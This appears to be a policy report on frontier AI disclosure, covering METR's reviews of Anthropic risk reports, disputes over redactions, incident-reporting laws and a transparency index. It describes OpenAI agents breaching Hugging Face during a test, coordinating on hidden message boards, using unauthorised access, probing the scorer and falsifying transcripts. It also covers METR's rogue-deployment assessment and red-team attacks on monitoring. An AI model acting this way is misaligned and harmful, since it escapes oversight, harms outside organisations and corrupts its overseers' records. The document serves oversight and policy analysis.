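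Suppose ten employees answer the survey and all of them say the model can't do the job. By the formula for zero successes from the section on test results, up to 26% of all users could still think it can. If one of those ten answers was actually blank, the limit rises to 28%. The miscount therefore barely changes the result, though it suggests that nobody checked the numbers very carefully. A bigger survey would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't show whether employees are right about the model.

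The step from "can't automate research" to "very low risk" is flawed for a different reason. A model that can't yet do the whole job alone could still speed up AI research a great deal, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. METR thought Anthropic had missed this possibility, which became the main issue a few months later.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own test results and the lack of any public reports by then of the model automating a key field. But it wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Stating this helps readers judge the model's risk separately from the quality of the company's evidence.

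METR also suggested fixes, including a larger survey with finer answer options and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. ai.rud.is notes that by August, the models had become too good for Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability to measure further progress. As a result, Anthropic was less sure of its "low" rating.

### Safety cases at OpenAI and reports at Google

A safety case has a narrower purpose than a risk report. The developer writes it to justify a particular step, such as letting its staff use a new model, and shouldn't take the step if the argument fails. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, and it also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. Checking before each step is better timed than reporting every few months, usually after the company has made its decisions.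 Safety cases are less useful to outsiders, who can examine one only if the company shares it, and a set of separate cases may not show the company's total risk.

Google's reports are closer to the EU model. With Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, for example, Google published a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The report states whether the model reached the threshold for each of the framework's risk areas. Readers can learn from this whether Google's own rules required more safeguards, but not necessarily how much risk remains, because the thresholds could be in the wrong place.

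A company could combine these approaches by writing a safety case for each big decision, publishing threshold results with each model, and using both as evidence in a regular report on everything it runs.

### Checks inside the company

Anthropic has its own staff examine a risk report before outsiders do. For the 2025 pilot, an internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed the report, and Anthropic published that review along with METR's. The team, METR and Anthropic's technical employees in general could read the text redacted from the public version. Anthropic asked both the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate.

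It redacted text whose publication would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal business secrets without enough public benefit to make up for that. Anthropic gave almost the same reasons for redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. The test for commercial information is sensible, but the company itself decides whether its text meets it, and has a clear interest in finding the public benefit small.

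Letting hundreds of employees read the full text is a useful safeguard, because many of them would know if a claim about training or monitoring was false and could object internally or go to the authorities. But they also tend to own stock in the company, share its assumptions and work under confidentiality agreements. They are probably better at catching false statements than at noticing that everyone around them is too optimistic.

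Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an external review of a risk report. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and it elects part of the company's board. The Trust hasn't used this power so far, perhaps because METR was already reviewing the reports voluntarily. The power would matter most if Anthropic stopped inviting reviewers or invited only friendly ones.

### METR's reviews and the terms behind them

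METR has done most of the outside reviews of frontier developers' risk claims. Its terms of access have varied a lot between engagements, and they affect how much readers can rely on each finding.

METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It considered its methods at the time too weak to withstand a developer that tried to game the review. For its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) received the full version, which included five passages withheld from the public. It also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

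METR published two versions of that review, one on the report as it first appeared and one on a revised text that Anthropic had sent METR. It did the same for the section on automated research and recommended that people read the original review. Keeping both versions is good practice because the company can fix its report while outsiders can still see what faults the reviewer found in the first version.

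METR started a more ambitious pilot exercise in February 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents METR's own assessment of four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) rather than comments on a company's argument. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down.

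METR then returned to Anthropic to review its August Risk Report. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. With the second review, it released its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| | Pilot with four companies | Assessment of Anthropic's research speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
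| Period | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Access to models | Most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | None to unreleased models, and METR didn't ask for it |
| Other access | Non-public information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress | Internal metrics, benchmark scores and forecasts, and about 15 interviews |
| Company's control over the text | No right to approve the report, but could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself | Could redact any non-public information; METR controlled the methods and conclusions |
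| What METR could disclose about redactions | Noted them only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Effect of redactions | None important to the conclusions, except where noted | Removed a majority of the most informative evidence |

The pilot gave METR more freedom than some earlier arrangements, under which companies had to approve certain reports before publication. But a company could leave at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR wouldn't have told anyone. Although all four companies stayed, if one had left because METR found something alarming, readers would have seen a report on the other three without knowing that a fourth had taken part.

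METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with the companies and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Because METR depends on access that companies can withdraw without much harm to themselves, a report written under these conditions is likely to be somewhat more favorable to them than the evidence warrants.

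Money is less of a problem. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment and used the free computing credits it received mostly to analyse data. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and free computing credits.

Some of METR's work tests safeguards directly. In March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. According to METR, both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Such tests can reveal mistakes that nobody at the company knows about, which a review of documents usually can't.

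### How fast was Anthropic's research?

The 2026 dispute over research speed shows how far a published statement can differ from the record behind it without being exactly false. A twofold speed-up matters here because Anthropic's policy uses it as the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

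In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

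METR was right about this, because the public sentence turned an uncertain estimate near a threshold into a flat statement that Anthropic was below it. Anthropic can fairly reply that its best estimate was below two and that it suspected the true figure was lower still, but nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Secrecy doesn't explain the choice, since "about twice as fast, possibly more" would help a competitor no more than "not yet twice as fast".

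In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. METR also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report could easily have assumed that they were still some way below it.

#### What METR measured

METR's own assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this estimate to well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. They wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

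The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

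Internal data supported a less reassuring conclusion than public data alone would have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise continued at the old pace. Once METR added the unreleased models, that explanation no longer fit the evidence well.

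METR then estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR published these conclusions but much less of the evidence for them.

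| METR's conclusion | What the public can read | What Anthropic redacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark analysis and its ranges | Many other kinds of supporting evidence |
| AI causes most of the speed-up | The estimate of about 80% | METR's reasons, according to Cotra |
| Nothing obvious prevents further acceleration | The conclusion | The analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz |

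#### What outsiders could still check

Researchers who haven't seen the redacted evidence can test whether the public numbers are consistent. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on this project and didn't see the unredacted report, shows how this estimate could be true even though models improve only twice as fast.

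Better models come from more training compute and from better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress in methods depends on the square root of the researchers' work, so they have to get 4 to 9 times as much done. Good ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. This is a rough model, and Cotra stresses the uncertainty, but it shows that the poll result isn't absurd.

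*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar model to challenge the 80% figure. A company whose researchers get much more done has good reason to give them more compute for experiments too. In the model, the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI quadruples the work researchers do and nothing else changes, progress is about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If the company also quadruples the compute for experiments, progress is 4 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is then below 50%.

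METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle this, because Tadepalli's argument is about research compute. For now, outsiders can only argue about which model is more plausible. To resolve the question, they would need to know how quickly Anthropic's research compute has grown and how much of that growth was a response to AI. They would also need METR's reasons for its estimate. The answer matters for policy because limits on research compute would be more effective if Tadepalli is right.

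#### Anthropic's reason and METR's reply

Anthropic told METR that the redacted evidence could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, publicly accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though exactly how much was hard to tell.

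METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It tried to limit the problem by including a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

Cotra read the published report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Less than three months earlier, the assessment had been "not yet by a factor of 2".

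### What a redaction statement can assure

A redaction statement is a short note, usually at the top of a review, on what the company removed and whether it matters. Readers of METR's November statement learn that an outsider saw the missing evidence and that the findings depended on it. They learn much less from "[Appendix redacted]" in a company's own table of contents. METR had a reason to be accurate, because a later leak could have badly embarrassed it if it had wrongly written that nothing important was missing.

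But the statement doesn't show that the conclusion follows from the evidence. According to METR, much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite unsure how to combine it. The two organisations had already disagreed about how strong a conclusion the February staff survey could support. Outsiders could follow that dispute because METR publicly described the survey's faults, but they can't follow a dispute about evidence they aren't allowed to see.

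A redaction statement also can't cover evidence the evaluator never received. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR in the autumn, although METR got more than it had expected. The statement doesn't cover relevant facts that a company leaves out of its own report either. When METR reviewed the February section on automated research, it had seen some non-public evidence, but it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

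In the four-company pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing text was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it described as subjective. It let companies remove a number of interesting details without a note. "No important redactions" therefore meant that METR's conclusions would stand without the missing text. The companies could still have removed details a reader would want to know.

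Evaluators could make these statements more useful without revealing any secrets. A statement on an invented review of Tarnwell might read:

> Tarnwell removed six passages. Four describe its training methods and are our main evidence that AI speeds up its research. We estimate that the speed-up is a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, but we would widen that range to 1 to 3 if we used only the public evidence. Tarnwell declined 3 of our 40 requests, and all 3 were about future models. Two members of our team disagree with the estimate and give their reasons below.

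The most valuable part is the estimate from public evidence alone. Readers who don't trust the evaluator can use its wider range, and everyone can see how much the hidden evidence changes the estimate. METR did something like this in words when it explained how it would have judged the February report without other evidence. The number of declined requests is also easy to publish, and a company that refuses half of them would need to explain why.

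Adding a second evaluator, as suggested in the previous section, would help more than a better statement. Anthropic would have to trust more people with confidential information, but it already lets its own technical staff read some of its risk reports unredacted.

### The UK committee's request

On 27 November 2026, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report by 4 December, in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) says Anthropic could instead explain each redaction individually.

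Anthropic did neither. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied for the company on the day of the deadline in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White gave the same reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and called them serious, but admitted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and described this as a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

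Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted a case for not publishing sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

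Byrne has the better argument on the reason Anthropic has given. Members of Parliament don't train AI models, so the information could help a competitor only if it leaked. A leak is a real risk because a committee has many members and staff and, unlike METR, isn't set up to guard trade secrets. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report in a secure room without taking copies, much as Illinois will allow developers to do with their auditors.

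The committee would also need help to understand the report. If METR's specialists found the evidence ambiguous after eleven weeks, politicians won't settle the matter in an afternoon. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, so it could read the report too and advise the committee on whether METR's conclusions are reasonable.

If Anthropic refuses again, the committee can formally demand documents, but it has little practical means of punishing a foreign company that doesn't send them. The US Congress has more power over a company based in California, and Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

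## Keeping disclosures current and reporting incidents

Risk reports start going out of date as soon as they appear. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the period up to 15 July, and the company's models and safeguards kept changing while METR was reviewing the report. Developers therefore need a way to tell readers what has changed since a document came out, and a much faster way to tell authorities about serious incidents.

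### When a published document stops being true

A model card needs updating when a new model version comes out, and it can also become misleading while the weights stay the same. Tarnwell's card became misleading in May 2027, when customers started using better agent software. A weaker filter, a new web-search tool or a better test could have the same effect. Some documents are wrong from the start, like Anthropic's February report, which relied on biological filters that weren't running on contractors' chats.

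The EU's Code of Practice, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists grounds for updating a Model Report, including further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, and evidence that the original assessment was inaccurate. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is also grounds for an update, so Tarnwell may have to reconsider its own report if a competitor's agent escapes from a test.

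A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish updating its report before it puts the changed version on the market. If something else prompts the update, the signatory has a "reasonable" time to finish it. The new report must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

The US state laws are looser. They require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, and developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Weakening a filter around an unchanged model might not count as a substantial modification.

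| Form of update | Best for | What readers may be unable to tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full new card | A new model | What changed since the last card |
| Short update | A new version with mostly the same safeguards | Whether the developer retested the parts it calls unchanged |
| Dated change log | A changed safeguard, a correction or a new finding | Whether the overall safety argument still holds after many small changes |
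| Edit without a notice | Spelling mistakes | That anything changed |

Short updates can hide a slow decline if each one compares the model only with the previous version. Suppose a filter misses 5% of disguised requests and each new version raises that rate by a tenth. Each change looks minor, but after ten new versions the filter misses about 13% (5% × 1.1¹⁰). Each update should therefore also compare results with those in the last full card.

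A change log entry for Tarnwell might read:

> **Version 1.2, 24 May 2027.** With new agent software, the model broke into our simulated network in 6 of 40 runs, up from the 1 of 40 we previously reported. The weights haven't changed. From today, only verified customers may use the model for automated security work. We will review this restriction by 30 June.

The old figure should stay visible, because a customer who relied on it in April needs to know that it has changed.

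### Late and missing cards

In 2025 three large developers released important models without a card.

| Model | Released | Card | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April, about three weeks later | Google called the release experimental and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | OpenAI said it wasn't a frontier model |
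| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but the company hadn't published the results |

Google's and OpenAI's explanations would be weaker under California's current law. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law's text, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Calling a public release "experimental" therefore wouldn't be enough to exempt it. The law also defines "frontier model" by training compute, so whether OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1 was right would depend on how much compute was used to train the model, which OpenAI hasn't published.

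Missing cards for major releases seem less of a problem in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both published long system cards for their flagship models this autumn. The larger gap is in disclosure about models that companies use only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, described below.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. It is any of these four events:

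- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the laws define it, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

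Under the first definition, if a thief copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model, the company wouldn't have to report the theft unless someone got hurt. California's whistleblower rules use a wider definition that also includes theft leading to property damage. An employee could therefore be protected for raising a concern about an event that the company doesn't have to report.

The fourth definition excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but the other three have no exception for tests. Most things that go wrong in tests don't injure anyone, so companies still won't have to report them, and they won't have to report near misses either.

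The EU's AI Act uses a broader definition. As quoted in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention separately. That deadline suggests that a company should report a break-in even if it could argue that the break-in did too little lasting damage to fall under the Act.

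The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't need its own report, but it can require an update to the Model Report. Any pattern of near misses connected to a later incident belongs in the report on that incident.

### Who hears about it, and when

A developer must first decide whether an event meets the definition of an incident and when the reporting deadline began to run. It then sends a short initial report and, in the EU, keeps sending updates until it resolves the incident. The New York rules in this table come from the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which applies from January 2027.

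| | California | New York | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that it happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
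| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | No separate deadline |
| First report | Date, why the event qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and its role, the response, advice to authorities |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
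| Public information | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals from 2028 | The Code doesn't require publication |

The EU's final report must include a root cause analysis that covers which inputs and outputs led to the incident and which safeguards failed. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). A California report can be a few sentences long and need not be expanded later. A report that short is enough to alert an emergency office, but it won't help other developers prevent the same problem.

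California's 24-hour reporting deadline applies only while someone is still in danger. If a model contributed to a death but the danger has passed, the developer has 15 days to report it. New York's deadline is harder to delay because the reporting period can start before the company has formally decided that an incident took place.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

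| 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage. The leaders in charge don't know how significant the agents' communication is, and testing later resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and expand their access |
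| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds details, and Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
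| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page one |

Hugging Face went public first, without knowing which model was responsible (Willison, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI published a statement that it called preliminary in its findings (OpenAI, 2026). It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It didn't mention the warning signs in May or the incident on 5 July.

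The update dated 28 July clarified that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. The company had also found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was under heavy pressure to share more.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers its investigation with Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The public had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but the investigators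 concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In other incidents too, a developer may base its first account on logs that the model has altered.

The investigation doesn't settle when OpenAI knew. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope. The dates for May and early July therefore rest on OpenAI's word, although the company had little reason to invent dates that make it look slow. OpenAI admitted in its August account that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false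 alarm.

OpenAI may have been less open about another incident. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. This became public in September, and OpenAI seems to have known for months by then. OpenAI couldn't have kept the Hugging Face attack quiet, because Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion and announced it. Voluntary disclosure is probably less reliable when the victim is a little-used wiki.

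### The timeline against the clocks

The result depends mostly on the starting date. The table shows when a report would have been due if each law had applied and the event had met that law's definition. It treats "late May" as May 31.

| Clock starts | California, 15 days | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 May, first signs noticed | 15 June | 3 June | 5 June |
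| 5 July, security incident opened | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July, link to Hugging Face found | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, OpenAI's public statement came well before all three, though a blog post doesn't replace a report to an authority. If they are counted from either earlier date, it would have missed all three. But nobody had broken into Hugging Face by those dates, so the first two rows show what a duty to report near misses could have achieved. A report by 10 July would have come a day before the main intrusion and might have led OpenAI to look more closely at what its agents were doing.

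California's law applied in July, but the incident fell outside its disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That seems right for the three definitions that require harm, because no injuries were reported and there was no sign of damage near $1 billion. Whether the incident meets the definition about deception is less clear, because agents falsified transcripts and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the company, and that the falsification was too minor to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

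**New York's law** wasn't in force yet. It uses the same definitions, so it would probably have led to the same answer, only sooner.

**The EU Code**, which OpenAI has signed, is the most likely of the three to cover the attack. It covers cyberattacks and applies throughout a model's life, with no exception for tests. It is less clear whether it covers a prototype that was never for sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied some private data. If the Code applied, the first report was due by 25 July and an update by 22 August. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent them, because the reports are confidential.

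OpenAI wants California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI had opposed the law and is the first major developer to ask for changes to it. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover agents that break into only the developer's own network. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's network, before and after that attack.

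State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also called it a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). There was little time to fix this in 2026, because the governor's deadline for signing bills was 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

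The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, has a similar gap. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report events only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger, but that attack happened during a test.

### Whether reporting duties discourage looking

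All three reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents may never have anything to report. OpenAI didn't run its monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the July tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Better monitoring would have helped prevent the attack, but it would also have made OpenAI accountable from an earlier date.

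Incident counts can make careful companies look worse than careless ones. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year. One monitors 90% of its agents' work and finds 18 of the incidents, while the other monitors 10% and finds two. The careful developer appears to have nine times as many incidents. Regulators should therefore ask companies what share of activity they monitor, as well as how many incidents they found.

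The most direct remedy is to require companies to look for incidents. OpenAI's proposal would do this for models in training and testing. The EU Code already requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report problems. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly act against their users' or developers' intentions, and have the most serious ones investigated in depth (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

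Confidential channels make it easier for companies to be candid. They would be especially useful for near misses, which are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. American pilots have sent confidential reports to NASA since the 1970s, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report them within ten days. AI developers have no equivalent. California encourages voluntary reports on models below its compute threshold, but not reports of near misses.

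Companies also need to know that an honest report won't be used against them. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. California's law penalises large developers that fail to report and offers no specific protection to those that do. A sensible rule would protect reporting without excusing the conduct that led to the incident, since otherwise a company could escape responsibility for recklessness by reporting it.

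Outside investigators face a similar problem. METR wrote that it knew its report could discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its wording and redactions. It stood by its conclusions. A legal duty to allow an investigation after the most serious incidents would remove much of this pressure, because the company could no longer avoid scrutiny by not inviting anyone.

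If a company would still rather not know about a problem, its employees may be the only people who can report it. SB 53 bans retaliation against certain employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

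These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains servers and notices agents leaving each other messages might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but that may not help if the company has broken no law. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. Under the EU Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities work-related information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it is true. California could adopt that broader wording to protect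 employees who see such risks, whatever their job description.

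## Judging whether a disclosure is complete and useful

Few people have time to read and compare different developers' system cards and risk reports. Several research groups do this and publish scores. But one group gave xAI 14 points out of 100 and another gave it about 80%, so readers need to know what each score measures.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as "general-purpose model".) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models.

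The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that went into the model, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens after release. One indicator covers how much computing power the final training run used, and another covers the thresholds at which the company considers a risk unacceptable. Each indicator comes with notes on what counts as an answer and, since 2025, an example of a good one.

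The researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025. Previously, a company could get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as vague as "text generation". Now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training. It can claim that outsiders can reproduce a test only if it publishes the code and prompts. The researchers are more lenient when a company doesn't have the information. For example, if it rents its computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by naming the supplier that does.

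A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not what it disclosed is good. A company that discloses reckless risk thresholds earns the same point as one that discloses careful thresholds.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers used an AI agent to help compile reports on six others from public sources. Microsoft, which had taken part in 2024, declined, as did Apple and Nvidia. One company said its team was too busy.

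Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and discussed the other 138. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, though many discussions went on longer. On average, companies clarified or updated 19 of their answers, which raised their final scores by 9.7 points. Some of the increase came from companies publishing information for the first time, so the process made them more open as well as correcting mistakes. It also favoured companies with staff available to respond.

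The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. A company writing its own report can include facts that nobody outside could have found. Companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on public material, such as a change log or published weights. The companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these points, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, so how the researchers got their information probably affects the scores a lot.

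The research team also discloses that the Stanford centre hosting the index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top-ranked company. The team says the partnerships didn't affect the scores, and it publishes every company's answers, so readers can check each of IBM's points.

### What companies disclose least

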